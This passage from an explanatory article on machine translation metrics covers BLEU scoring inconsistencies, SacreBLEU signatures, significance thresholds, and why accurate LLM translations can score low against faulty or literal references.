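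Whether that advantage exists depends on the systems. An invented example can't show whether it does, or how often real systems reverse a meaning. If such errors are rare, and the systems that make them also match fewer words elsewhere, BLEU can rank the systems correctly even though it gives the errors nearly full credit.

Using a single reference also affects the scores. Suppose a second translator had written "the committee turned down the plan because it cost too much". The paraphrase now differs from one reference by a single word, "panel", and its BLEU score rises from 9.4 to 80.7, while the translation that reverses the meaning stays at 70.7. METEOR and ROUGE-L, which take the better of the two comparisons, also score the paraphrase slightly higher (0.91 against 0.90 on both metrics). The second reference helps this much because it happens to use nearly all the same words as the paraphrase,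 and a reference with different wording would have helped much less.

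## SacreBLEU and the comparison of scores between papers

In the previous section, adding a second reference raised the BLEU score of an unchanged candidate. The score also depends on other choices, including the tokeniser, the treatment of capital letters and the smoothing method, so two researchers can correctly score the same translations on the same test set and still publish different numbers. In 2018 Post measured how much such numbers can differ and released SacreBLEU, a program meant to standardise these choices.

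### What changes the score

Smoothing matters least, because zero counts are rare over a whole test set. The number of references can matter a great deal. NIST's Arabic-to-English and Chinese-to-English test sets had four references per sentence, and systems scored in the high 40s and later in the low 50s. Post worried that people remember these scores as typical of a language pair and forget that they were computed with four references.

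Tokenisation changes the score even with a single reference. Suppose the reference is "the rich-text editor crashed" and the candidate is "the rich-text editor failed". If the tokeniser keeps "rich-text" as one word, three of the candidate's four words match, and the BLEU score is 59.5 with exponential smoothing. If it splits "rich-text" into "rich" and "text", four of five words match, as does one 4-gram, and the score is 66.9.

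Papers often distinguish "tokenised BLEU" from "detokenised BLEU". Despite the names, both scores count words in tokenised text. For tokenised BLEU, researchers split the output and the reference into tokens with their own tools before scoring. For detokenised BLEU, they supply ordinary text and the scoring program tokenises it.

To test how much this matters, Post took the translations of "online-B", a WMT 2017 system, and processed them and their references in several ways. The first column of the table uses the tokeniser from Moses, a widely used translation toolkit. The second also splits compounds. The third replaces every word that occurs fewer than twice in the training data with a placeholder. The last two leave the tokenising to WMT's official scoring script, first with capital letters and then without.

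| Direction | Moses tokeniser | Compounds split | Rare words masked | WMT script | WMT script, case ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Czech | 20.7 | 20.7 | 20.9 | 20.1 | 20.6 |
| English to German | 25.8 | 26.1 | 26.5 | 26.6 | 27.2 |
| English to Finnish | 22.2 | 22.6 | 25.4 | 22.0 | 22.4 |
| English to Latvian | 16.9 | 17.0 | 18.7 | 17.9 | 18.5 |
| English to Russian | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.8 | 32.0 | 32.8 |
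| English to Turkish | 18.5 | 18.7 | 20.6 | 19.9 | 20.4 |
| Czech to English | 26.8 | 26.9 | 26.9 | 27.4 | 28.4 |
| German to English | 31.2 | 31.7 | 31.4 | 33.0 | 34.2 |
| Finnish to English | 26.6 | 26.9 | 27.6 | 27.6 | 28.5 |
| Latvian to English | 21.1 | 21.3 | 22.7 | 22.0 | 23.0 |
| Russian to English | 36.4 | 36.7 | 37.5 | 36.9 | 37.8 |
| Turkish to English | 24.4 | 24.7 | 25.2 | 25.6 | 26.4 |

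Even without the masked and case-insensitive columns, the scores for a single direction differ by 0.5 to 1.8 points, and by about 1 point on average. Many papers report smaller gains than that for a new method. The largest gap is for German to English, where the Moses tokeniser gives 31.2 and WMT's script 33.0. Ignoring case adds another 1.2 points, so one paper could report 31.2 and another 34.2 for the same translations.

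No fixed correction can convert BLEU scores computed with WMT's script into scores computed with the Moses tokeniser, because the WMT scores are higher in nine translation directions and lower in three (from English into Czech, Finnish and Russian).

Masking has the largest effect, 3.2 points for English to Finnish. Older translation systems had a limited vocabulary and wrote a placeholder for any word outside it. If researchers apply the same rule to the reference, all its rare words become the same placeholder, so unrelated rare words count as matches. Post included this column to show a mistake that could easily happen, not a common practice.

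According to Post, scores are incompatible mainly because users process the reference themselves. BLEU measures precision against the reference's n-grams, so any change to the reference changes what counts as a match. Researchers can easily make this mistake because they have to tokenise their training data anyway and may run the same script on every file. An early version of Post's workflow processed the reference, which changed scores by half a point.

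*Computing and reporting BLEU scores*, a 2020 blog post for translation researchers, gives an example from a university course in which scoring tokenised text with the scoring program's own tokeniser switched off raised BLEU by about 3 points, and ignoring case raised it by 1. The post also argues against choosing the most accurate tokeniser for each language, because a better tokeniser doesn't necessarily bring BLEU closer to human judgements, and a private one makes the score impossible to compare with anyone else's.

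Readers often can't work out which method a paper used. Post checked seven well-known papers and could not determine the exact method in four of them, including the 2017 paper by Vaswani and colleagues that introduced the transformer. Even the test set can be ambiguous. WMT 2014's English-to-German set exists in two versions, one of 2,737 sentences and one of 3,004, because the organisers removed some sentences during the evaluation and restored them afterwards. Many researchers didn't know this and never stated which version they had used.

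### What SacreBLEU does

Researchers in parsing, the automatic analysis of sentence structure, had avoided this problem for decades by sharing one scoring program with one file of settings. Translation researchers had several programs, each with a drawback. The Moses script multi-bleu required text that the user had already tokenised. WMT's official script, mteval-v13a, tokenised the text itself but accepted only files in a special markup format. A later script dropped that requirement, but users still had to handle the reference themselves.

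Post's solution was to keep the reference away from the user. To score a system on a WMT test set with SacreBLEU, a researcher goes through four steps:

1. Ask the program for the source text, which it downloads.
2. Translate the text.
3. Undo any tokenising that the translation system needed, so that the output is ordinary text.
4. Pass the output to the program, naming the test set and the language pair.

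The program then fetches the reference, tokenises both texts the same way, and prints the score with a "signature", a short line that records the settings. Its scores match those of WMT's official script. LLMs already write ordinary text, so the third step usually takes no work.

In an example from SacreBLEU's documentation, an English-to-German system scores 20.8 on the WMT 2017 test set. The program also prints the four precisions (54.4, 26.6, 14.9 and 8.7 percent), the brevity penalty (1.000) and the total lengths of the candidates (62,880 words) and the references (61,287 words). The geometric mean of the four precisions is 20.8, so a reader can check the score from the output.

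The ratio of output length to reference length can reveal a fault that the BLEU score alone doesn't explain, but papers rarely report it. Marie and colleagues took the output of a Japanese-to-English system from WMT 2020 and replaced its last sentence with one word repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell from 25.5 to 18.7 because the extra words enlarged the denominators of all four precisions. They would also have made the length ratio unusually high.

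### Reading a signature

For BLEU at WMT 2025, Lavie and colleagues published the signature `nrefs:1|case:mixed|eff:no|tok:13a|smooth:exp|v:2.3.1`. Its fields mean the following:

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| nrefs:1 | There is one reference per segment. |
| case:mixed | "The" and "the" are different words. |
| eff:no | The "effective order" option for very short segments is off. |
| tok:13a | The tokeniser follows the rules of WMT's script mteval-v13a. |
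| smooth:exp | Exponential smoothing replaces any zero counts. |
| v:2.3.1 | This is version 2.3.1 of SacreBLEU. |

The 13a rules rely on spaces between words, so the tokeniser field differs for translations into Chinese, Japanese and Korean. For Chinese, it is tok:zh. This tokeniser separates the Chinese characters from one another and applies the 13a rules to everything else. For Japanese and Korean, the fields are tok:ja-mecab and tok:ko-mecab, named after the program MeCab and its Korean version, which divide a sentence into words by analysing its grammar.

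The choice of tokeniser matters far more for Japanese than for European languages. In one Japanese example from SacreBLEU's documentation, the same translations score 2.1 with the 13a tokeniser and 14.5 with MeCab. SacreBLEU picks the right tokeniser if the user names the language pair, but it doesn't detect the language of the text.

The signature for spBLEU at WMT 2025 differs only in the tokeniser field, which reads tok:flores200. The name refers to FLORES-200, a collection of the same sentences in about 200 languages.

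Other software copies SacreBLEU only in part. The Python library TorchMetrics leaves smoothing off by default, and its documentation page, *Sacre BLEU Score*, lists the 13a and Chinese tokenisers but no Japanese or Korean one.

The 2018 version of the SacreBLEU signature recorded the language pair and the test set (for example, "l.en-de" and "t.wmt14"). In the examples for version 2.0.0, the signature contains neither, even when the user has named a test set. Two scores with identical signatures may therefore come from different test sets and language pairs, so papers have to report both separately.

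### What a shared tool leaves open

SacreBLEU can protect the reference only if it downloads the reference itself. It also accepts reference files from the user, which is necessary for any new or private test set, and then a user can alter the text before the program sees it. Marie and colleagues showed the effect with two systems from WMT 2020, one translating from Japanese into English and the other from Chinese into English. They processed the translations and references in ways that are common in research, and scored every version with SacreBLEU:

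| Processing before scoring | Japanese, BLEU | Japanese, chrF | Chinese, BLEU | Chinese, chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 | 0.536 | 36.6 | 0.653 |
| Lower-casing | 26.9 | 0.549 | 38.2 | 0.664 |
| Uniform punctuation | 25.5 | 0.537 | 37.8 | 0.657 |
| Moses tokeniser | 26.7 | 0.541 | 37.1 | 0.653 |
| Moses tokeniser, uniform punctuation | 26.8 | 0.541 | 38.5 | 0.659 |
| The same, with finer splitting | 27.8 | 0.541 | 39.5 | 0.659 |

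The BLEU scores rise by up to 2.3 points for Japanese and 2.9 for Chinese. All the rows could have the same SacreBLEU signature, because the changes happened before the text reached SacreBLEU. chrF counts characters, so it is much less sensitive to tokenisation, but lower-casing still raises the score.

These differences are large enough to reverse a ranking. NiuTrans, the best Japanese-to-English system by BLEU, scored 26.6 without any processing, ahead of Tohoku-AIP-NTT, whose score of 25.5 is in the table. If a paper compared a copied score of 26.6 for NiuTrans with a tokenised score of 27.8 for Tohoku-AIP-NTT, Tohoku-AIP-NTT would rank higher.

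Marie and colleagues found in their survey that before 2015, papers seldom compared their systems with scores copied from earlier work, but nearly 40% did in 2019 and 2020. SacreBLEU was gaining users but was still far from universal, and some papers compared its scores with those of other tools or left out the signature. In 2019 and 2020, 38 papers (17.4%) had all the faults the survey looked for. They relied on BLEU alone, copied scores, did not use SacreBLEU, did no significance test, and compared systems that used different data.

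The last of these faults arises in preparing the training data, not in scoring. Marie and colleagues trained an English-to-German system that scored 30.9 BLEU when they discarded training sentences longer than 120 word fragments, and 26.6 when they lowered the limit to 60. Papers often don't mention such filtering. If two systems' training data were filtered differently, the difference in their scores may come from the data and not from the method that the paper proposes.

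Marie and colleagues recommend against comparing scores copied from other papers. Where this is unavoidable, they advise comparing only scores that a tool such as SacreBLEU has computed in exactly the same way. For some WMT test sets, SacreBLEU can download the translations that earlier competitors submitted, so researchers can rescore them instead of copying scores.

A copied score is also hard to check if the paper doesn't name the software. *Automatic Metrics in Natural Language Generation* (2024), a survey of text generation research in general, found that authors named the library for only 34.2% of the metrics in papers at INLG, a language generation conference, and 42.6% at ACL, a leading language processing conference. The survey recommends SacreBLEU's signatures as an example to follow.

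### METEOR and ROUGE-L

METEOR and ROUGE-L have no scoring tool as widely adopted as SacreBLEU, and the packages in use can give very different scores. Ecosyste.ms' *Meh-Tricks*, a copy of the notes from a student research project at the University of Göttingen, compares METEOR packages on some 13,000 news articles. The "summary" of each article was its first three sentences, and the reference was a set of human-written highlights.

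| Packages | METEOR |
|---|---|
| Four that run the original Java program | 0.217 to 0.221 |
| language-evaluation | 0.167 |
| VizSeq | 0.332 |
| NLTK and Hugging Face's evaluate | 0.382 |

The two packages in the last row agree because Hugging Face calls NLTK's function. That function has no paraphrase table, and Hugging Face runs it with the 2005 constants. The Java program uses later constants, which penalize fragmentation much more heavily. With the 2011 English constants, a text whose chunks average ten words loses 38% of its score, compared with 0.05% under the 2005 constants. This heavier penalty probably explains much of the gap. The test used summaries, so the gap may be larger or smaller for translations.

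Papers seldom give enough information to tell the versions apart. The Göttingen project searched a collection of research papers for the word "meteor" and found it in 1,613. About a third named a software package, and none listed METEOR's parameters. Among those that named a package, roughly 60% used the Java program and 40% used NLTK's version. According to Ecosyste.ms, people who use NLTK's version cite the METEOR 1.5 paper, although NLTK implements a much earlier version. The figures are rough because the search was automatic and nobody removed irrelevant papers by hand.

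METEOR also has the tokenisation problem that SacreBLEU was meant to solve. NLTK requires text already split into words. Hugging Face's module splits the text itself, but only with newer versions of NLTK. The Java program has an option that normalises plain text, and Denkowski recommends different settings when the references are already tokenised.

For ROUGE, the main evidence is Grusky's *Rogue Scores* (2023), on which the Göttingen project modelled its work. Grusky reviewed 2,834 papers that reported ROUGE scores. Only 5% listed their parameters, 35% cited a software package, and 20% gave enough information to reproduce the evaluation. Grusky also concluded that thousands of papers had used packages with defects that produce incorrect scores. For ROUGE-L, the settings that matter most include the weight β, the stemmer, and whether a text is scored as one sequence or sentence by sentence,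 and a paper that reports only "ROUGE-L" specifies none of these.

### How large a difference has to be

Even when two systems' BLEU scores come from the same program, with the same settings and references, the difference between them may be due to the particular sentences in the test set. SacreBLEU can test for this with bootstrap resampling. It draws segments at random from the test set, with replacement, to build a new test set of the same size, and scores both systems on it. It does this 1,000 times and estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one.

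SacreBLEU's documentation gives an example that compares two systems on WMT 2017's English-to-German test set. The baseline has a BLEU score of 26.6 and the other system scores 26.7. The p-value is 0.31, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A second test, which randomly swaps the two systems' outputs, gives a p-value of 0.81. The systems' chrF scores, 55.9 and 56.3, do differ significantly (p = 0.024), so the answer can depend on the metric.

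A large difference isn't always significant either. The output that ended in 10,000 repetitions of one word scored 6.8 BLEU points lower than the original, but Marie and colleagues found no significant difference between them. The two outputs differed in only one sentence, which a bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the time. In those samples, the outputs were identical.

Such a test needs both systems' translations, so researchers can't run it on a copied score. Many don't run it on their own scores either. In each year of the survey, at most 65% of papers included a significance test, and the share fell sharply after 2016. Most papers relied on the size of the difference instead. By custom, many researchers treat a gain of 0.5 BLEU points as a real improvement.

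Lavie and colleagues calculated how large a difference in BLEU must be before it is likely to be statistically significant. They pooled the 14 language pairs with references at WMT 2025 and, for every pair of systems, recorded the difference in BLEU and the result of a bootstrap test. They then fitted a non-decreasing curve that estimates the probability of a significant result from the size of the difference. The curve reaches 80% at 0.87 BLEU points.

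They then repeated the calculation with human ratings in place of the bootstrap test, asking how large a BLEU difference has to be before the raters' scores for the two systems are also likely to differ significantly. Here the curve reaches 80% at 3.0 points. The table gives both thresholds for five metrics:

| Metric | 80% chance that the metric's difference is significant | 80% chance that the human difference is significant |
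|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| spBLEU | 0.75 | 4.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET-22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.64 | 2.9 |

For all five metrics, the second threshold is at least three times the first. A lead of 1.5 BLEU points is therefore probably not due to chance in the test set, but it is weak evidence that people would see a difference in quality. COMET-22's thresholds are small only because its scores use a much smaller scale.

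The same calculation on WMT 2024's data, for three language pairs separately, gave similar results for the first threshold and very different ones for the second:

| Direction, WMT 2024 | BLEU difference significant | Human difference significant |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.97 | 5.4 |
| English to Spanish | 0.93 | 11 |
| Japanese to Chinese | 0.89 | 1.4 |

The values in the first column are all above the customary 0.5. Those in the second column vary widely, partly because each language pair had few systems. When the organisers left out one system at a time and predicted its results from the others, the precision for BLEU on English to Spanish ranged from 0 to 100%. The 2025 figure of 3.0 is steadier, with a precision of 86 to 92% in a similar check. However, it is an average over 14 language pairs and may be far off for any one of them.

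Both thresholds also depend on the size of the test set. With more segments, smaller differences become significant, so 0.87 is a guide only for test sets like WMT's. Lavie and colleagues warn against using the thresholds in place of significance tests or human evaluation.

Passing the test doesn't mean the system with the higher score is better. At WMT 2020, NiuTrans led Tohoku-AIP-NTT by 1.1 BLEU points in Japanese-to-English translation. The difference was statistically significant and exceeded the 0.87 threshold, but the human raters ranked Tohoku-AIP-NTT first.

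## Good translations that score low

BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L measure how closely a translation matches a particular human version, so a correct translation that is worded differently can score low. WMT's 2024 English-to-German test set came with two human translations. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026), a study of how metrics react to faulty references, scored one against the other on 73 segments where annotators had found no errors in either. The average chrF score was 59.9 out of 100. BLEU scores would usually be lower, because BLEU matches whole words rather than character sequences.

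Two correct translations of one headline can have very little in common by these measures. The English is "Time is running out for Iran nuclear deal, Germany says". Raunak, Menezes and colleagues (2023), in *Do GPTs Produce Less Literal Translations?*, quote the German of two systems:

- Microsoft Translator: "Die Zeit für das Atomabkommen mit dem Iran läuft ab, sagt Deutschland"
- text-davinci-003, an early GPT model: "Deutschland sagt, die Zeit für das iranische Atomabkommen läuft ab"

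The GPT version moves "Germany says" to the front and writes "the Iranian nuclear deal" instead of "the nuclear deal with Iran". If the Microsoft version were the human reference, the GPT version would score 16.9 on BLEU, 0.70 on METEOR and 0.64 on ROUGE-L. If the GPT version were the reference, the Microsoft version would score 16.7 on BLEU. (The METEOR and ROUGE-L figures ignore capitals and punctuation, and METEOR uses exact matches and the 2005 weights.)

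### Less literal translation

Older neural systems often stay close to the wording and word order of the source. Raunak and colleagues tested whether LLMs do this less by comparing Microsoft Translator and the winning system of WMT 2021 with text-davinci-003 and its predecessor, text-davinci-002. They used a program to match source words with their counterparts in the translation, then counted the unmatched source words and measured how far the translation departed from the source's word order. Both numbers rise as a translation becomes freer, but also when it leaves something out, so they are informative only for translations of similar quality.

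In translations out of English, the GPT models scored higher on both measures than the older systems. An automatic quality estimate that uses no reference rated their output about as good or better. The pattern was less consistent for translations into English. The researchers also asked people which of two translations was more literal, using 100 pairs in each of six language directions. People chose Microsoft's version 277 times and the GPT version 193 times, and called most of the rest equal. Microsoft's version was ahead in every direction, but the margin from English to Russian was only 41 to 37.

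The difference was largest for idioms. For "He survived by the skin of his teeth", an older system wrote "Il a survécu par la peau de ses dents", which translates the English word for word and isn't a French idiom. GPT-3 wrote "Il a survécu de justesse" (he narrowly survived). On 5,712 English sentences with idioms, text-davinci-002 left 18.1% of the source words without a counterpart in the translation, compared with 14.5% for the WMT winner. Its quality estimate was slightly higher.

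Overlap metrics can give the better French a higher score only if the human translator happened to use similar words. If the reference is "Il l'a échappé belle", a common French idiom for a narrow escape, GPT-3's version and the word-for-word version each share only "Il" and the full stop with it.

Raunak and colleagues suggest that older systems are literal partly because of their training data. These systems learn from sentence pairs from the web, many of them very literal and some produced by earlier translation programs. Even good human translations differ from text originally written in the same language, an effect known as translationese. LLMs learn to translate without explicit training on such pairs, which may make their translations less literal.

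Translationese affects the references as well. If a professional translator stays close to the source, a literal system will match the reference more often than a free one, regardless of quality. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell put part of the blame on references in the title of a 2020 paper, *BLEU might be guilty but references are not innocent*. A second, freer reference would reduce the bias. With both German headlines as references, both translations would score 100 on BLEU. One way to get a second reference is to paraphrase an existing one. According to Kim and colleagues, Thompson and Post proposed this in 2020 to make overlap scores less variable.

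LLM translations of the time typically scored much lower on BLEU than those of dedicated systems, and Raunak and colleagues wrote that the gains in performance did not show up in such metrics. Freer translation is a plausible reason, but their experiment didn't test this because it didn't include BLEU. Both GPT models are also long out of date, and current LLMs may be more or less literal.

### Sixty translations of Galen

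*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) compared the three metrics with the judgement of specialists on translations of two works by Galen, a Greek physician of the second century. *On Mixtures* explains Galen's theory of bodily qualities and has two recent English translations. *On the Composition of Drugs according to Kinds* is a long book of recipes, mostly for wound plasters, that nobody had translated into English.

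The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translate ten passages of about 215 words from each work, which gave 60 translations. They used the two published translations of *On Mixtures* as its references. For the drug book, a team member wrote a single reference.

At least two experts marked the errors in each translation without knowing which model produced it, then agreed on a final list. They compared the translations with the Greek rather than with a reference translation. Their version of MQM covers terminology and accuracy but not style. It adds critical errors, worth 25 points each, to the usual minor and major ones. The score is 100 minus the number of error points per 100 words, so a 200-word translation with three minor errors and one major one (8 points) scores 96.

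| Average score | *On Mixtures* | Drug book |
|---|---|---|
| Human (MQM) | 95.2 | 79.9 |
| BLEU | 33.3 | 17.1 |
| METEOR | 48.3 | 42.5 |
| ROUGE-L | 54.1 | 47.1 |
| chrF++ | 55.3 | 49.3 |
| COMET | 80.1 | 76.3 |

(chrF++ is a version of chrF that also counts whole words.)

Most of the gap in the human scores comes from two passages of the drug book full of rare names for minerals and plants, which all three models translated very badly. Without these two passages and a third difficult one, the drug book's human average is 93.1, only 2.1 points below that of *On Mixtures*, but its BLEU score is still 47% lower.

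The references explain at least part of this, because BLEU can count matches with both published translations of *On Mixtures*, while the drug book has only one reference. METEOR and ROUGE-L, which use only the better of two references, were 9% and 14% lower on the same passages. The models may also have seen the translations of *On Mixtures* in training and repeated some of their phrases. Zainaldin and colleagues consider this likely to some degree, but BLEU scores against either translation alone were only 13 to 36, far below what copying would produce.

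Some of the best translations in the study had the lowest BLEU scores:

| Translation from the drug book | Human score | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Passage 6, ChatGPT | 95.7 | 9.1 |
| Passage 6, Claude | 97.9 | 13.8 |
| Passage 7, ChatGPT | 97.8 | 17.6 |

The experts gave ChatGPT's version of passage 6 a score of 97.9, above the 92.3 that ChatGPT averaged on *On Mixtures*, but the passage's BLEU score was less than a third of ChatGPT's average of 31.4 on that book. The person who wrote the reference for passage 6 also helped to rate the translations, and evidently didn't mind that they were worded differently. The experts ignored style, so the 97.9 measures accuracy, not how well the translation reads.

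The next table gives the correlation between each metric and the human scores.

| Metric | All 60 translations | *On Mixtures* (30) | Drug book (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.45 | −0.08 | 0.42 |
| METEOR | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| chrF++ | 0.53 | 0.00 | 0.55 |
| COMET | 0.60 | −0.07 | 0.62 |
| BLEURT | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.18 |
| BERTScore | 0.75 | −0.10 | 0.85 |

BERTScore compares words by numerical representations of their meaning in context, and BLEURT is a trained metric. The ranking of the metrics is uncertain because there are only 60 translations. BLEU's correlation could plausibly be between 0.22 and 0.63, and METEOR's between 0.32 and 0.69.

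No metric, not even the trained ones, had a meaningful correlation with the human scores on *On Mixtures*, where nearly all the translations were good. The correlations on the drug book depend heavily on the two passages where the models failed. METEOR's correlation for all 60 translations falls from 0.53 to 0.26 when calculated from ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values. On the drug book, only BERTScore and COMET had a significant rank correlation.

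A metric can look useful on a test set that mixes good translations with terrible ones, yet be useless for choosing between two good ones. This is partly statistical, since any correlation shrinks when the scores are all close together. But most users of current LLMs have to choose between good translations.

The study also illustrates how much scores depend on the choice of reference. Zainaldin and colleagues scored the translations of *On Mixtures* against each published version separately. The overlap metrics gave higher scores against Ian Johnston's version in 67% to 73% of comparisons, while COMET gave higher scores against the version by P. N. Singer and Philip van der Eijk in 77%. Both versions came from respected academic publishers.

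### When the low score is deserved

A low BLEU score can also reflect a real fault. In *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, Wróblewska and Żuk (2025) trained Bielik-11B, a Polish LLM, to write gender-inclusive Polish, which names both women and men where traditional Polish uses masculine forms for everyone. They then compared 57 of its English-to-Polish translations of European legal texts that had high BLEU scores with 57 that had low ones. A human evaluator rated each translation from 1 to 5 on five criteria.

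| Criterion | High BLEU | Low BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.05 | 1.33 |
| Clarity | 4.95 | 4.33 |
| Structure | 4.63 | 3.02 |
| Correctness of the Polish | 4.97 | 4.51 |
| Gender-inclusive language | 4.25 | 3.58 |

The low-scoring translations were clear and grammatical, but much of the content was missing or wrong. The model left out passages, invented items in lists, and sometimes gave several paraphrases of the same passage one after another. The low BLEU scores were therefore justified.

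The averages also limit how many of the 57 translations could have been good. The lowest possible rating is 1, so an average of 1.33 for completeness means the translations received only 19 points above the minimum in total. A translation rated 5 uses four of those points, so at most four of the 57 can have been fully complete. In the Galen study, by contrast, some of the best translations scored low. The Polish translations came from a much smaller model that often failed badly, and BLEU is better at detecting such failures than at comparing good translations.

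BLEU also scores some good translations too low in gender-inclusive Polish, which has several accepted ways of naming both genders. One translation of "This year's Oscar winners posed on the red carpet" writes out the masculine and feminine forms in full: "Tegoroczni laureaci i tegoroczne laureatki Oscarów pozowali i pozowały na czerwonym dywanie." Another abbreviates them: `Tegoroczn*i/e laurea*ci/tki Oscarów pozowa*li/ły na czerwonym dywanie.` Wróblewska and Żuk treat the two as equivalent when they score proofreading. With the full version as the reference, the abbreviated one scores 13.3 BLEU, because the tokeniser splits it at every asterisk and slash.

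### Translations for a particular reader

Users can tell an LLM who a translation is for, and the result may then differ from a reference written without a particular audience in mind. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, measured the effect on 504 test items translated from English into French, Indonesian, Ukrainian, Khmer and Javanese. Google's Gemma models translated each item with and without a short instruction about the audience and tone. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave each translation two scores from 0 to 100, one for how well it preserved the meaning and one for how well it suited the instruction.

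For models with at least 12 billion parameters, the instructions raised the rating for meaning by an average of 2.6 points and the rating for suitability by 10.2. But chrF++ fell by 3.7 to 11.1 points in all five languages, and XCOMET, a newer relative of COMET, also fell.

In one of the French examples, the source is "I am glad that you agree", and the instruction is to write a casual, sarcastic message between two friends. Without the instruction, the model wrote "Je suis content(e) que vous soyez d'accord", with the formal "vous". With it, the model wrote "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement." The two versions share only "que" and "d'accord". Merx and colleagues found that the reference translations in their test set were often rather formal, so a casual translation loses matches with the reference even when the user asked for a casual tone.

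The judge saw the instructions and chrF++ did not, so it is no surprise that they disagree. The judge and the translation models also both come from Google, which could bias the ratings, although the main results held when the researchers repeated the test with Alibaba's Qwen model. Human ratings support the judge. One native speaker per language rated 160 translations, and the table gives the correlation of each automatic score with these ratings for preserving the meaning:

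| Target language | LLM judge | XCOMET | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Indonesian | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| Ukrainian | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Khmer | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Javanese | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.35 |

Merx and colleagues didn't test BLEU, METEOR or ROUGE-L. BLEU scores would probably fall too, since changing "vous" to "tu" also changes the verb, and each changed word stops several n-grams from matching. The problem mainly affects informal text. Instructions made the largest difference to conversations and social media posts, and almost none to news, which most older test sets consist of.

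### Errors in the reference

The reference may also be wrong. Kim and colleagues collected the results of three years of WMT evaluations in which annotators used MQM to mark errors in both the human references and the machine translations. A human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in none of three in 2024. In 2024 the reference came second of 15 for Japanese to Chinese and eighth of 15 for English to Spanish, and the two references for English to German came sixth and ninth of 19.

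Between 19% and 87% of the reference segments contained at least one error, depending on the language pair. Some of this variation comes from how strict the annotators were, and many of the errors were minor style issues. But where the reference has a wrong word, a translation that uses the right one loses a match.

Lavie and colleagues looked for the effect in the WMT 2025 results. They compared five language pairs in which the human reference was alone in the top group with three in which it ranked around tenth (English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German). For each metric, they averaged system-level agreement with human raters, measured by soft pairwise accuracy, over each set. The table shows the change in this average from the pairs with good references to those with poor ones.

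| Metric | Uses the reference | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | yes | −0.152 |
| BLEU | yes | −0.151 |
| BERTScore | yes | −0.148 |
| spBLEU | yes | −0.143 |
| COMET-22 | yes | −0.043 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | no | −0.030 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | no | +0.199 |

The overlap metrics and BERTScore lost far more than COMET-22, which also uses the source text. Several LLM judges, which don't see the reference, agreed with people more closely where the references were poor.

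The two sets of language pairs also differ in other ways. The pairs with good references include English to Icelandic and English to Estonian, which have less training data. Machine translations into such languages vary more in quality, so BLEU can rank them more easily, while small LLMs are probably worse at judging them. So some of the 0.151 drop may come from the languages rather than the references. The contest did not include METEOR or ROUGE-L.

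Comparing segments within one language pair avoids that problem. Kim and colleagues scored one of the two English-to-German references of 2024 against the other, using only the 288 segments in which the scored reference had no errors. Its average chrF score was 59.9, as mentioned earlier, in the 73 segments where the other reference was also free of errors, and 52.2 in the 215 where the other reference had an error.

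The faulty references can't explain the whole difference. COMETKiwi, a trained metric that doesn't use references, also gave the second group lower scores, 0.895 against 0.963 for the first. The segments that one translator got wrong may be harder and have more possible translations, or the annotators may have missed errors in the other version.

For a more controlled test, Kim and colleagues damaged references on purpose. They started with human-corrected translations of 705 English segments into German, Chinese and Korean. They made seven damaged copies of each reference, and scored the same machine translation against the original and each copy. They tested chrF (chrF++ for German and Korean) but not BLEU. The table shows the average change for six of the seven kinds of damage:

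| Damage to the reference | Change in chrF |
|---|---|
| Replaced by a translation in another language | −40.0 |
| Replaced by a neighbouring segment | −26.9 |
| Parts left in English | −25.5 |
| Typing errors | −19.7 |
| Neighbouring segment added | −13.0 |
| Meaning reversed by adding or removing a negation | −5.3 |

The translation stays the same throughout, so the losses in score come entirely from the reference. Reversing the reference's meaning lowers the score least, because it changes only a word or two. None of these six kinds of damage changed which system chrF ranked higher in more than two of 36 pairs of translation systems. Damage that affects every system equally mostly leaves the ranking unchanged, which fits BLEU's assumption that differences in style cancel out. They may not cancel out when the reference resembles some systems' translations more than others'.

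The seventh kind of damage replaced names in the reference with other names of the same type, such as one person's name with another's. The program spaCy found the names, and GPT-5.5 suggested the replacements. According to Kim and colleagues, chrF scored the faulty reference higher in 98% of segments, by an average of 43 points.

It is hard to see how changing names could cause this rise, since the rest of the reference stays the same and the score should fall or barely change. The rise was also largest, at 49 points, in segments where the fewest names changed, and fell to 33 points where the most did. This suggests that the swaps lowered the score and something else raised it. In one example from the benchmark, the original German reference is "Wenn sie aufgeladen ist, habe ich eine Laufzeit von etwa 4 Stunden." and the damaged version is "Weber aufgeladen hält es ungefähr 4 Stunden." The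 two share only "aufgeladen", "4" and "Stunden", so far more than a name has changed. The damaged versions were probably made from another translation, one closer to the machine output. If so, the 43-point rise is weak evidence of how chrF treats wrong names.

### Extra text around a good translation

An LLM asked for a translation may add an introduction, a note or a second version. Lavie and colleagues list such verbose output among the new problems LLMs have created for translation evaluation. Overlap metrics count the extra words as part of the translation.

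The drop in score from extra text is easy to calculate with the reference from an earlier section, "the committee rejected the proposal because it was too expensive". Suppose an LLM reproduces it word for word but either puts "here is the translation" in front or adds "or the panel turned down the plan because it cost too much" at the end, to offer the user a choice.

| Output | Words | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
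|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation only | 10 | 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With the introduction | 14 | 67.7 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| With the alternative | 22 | 41.2 | 0.89 | 0.63 |

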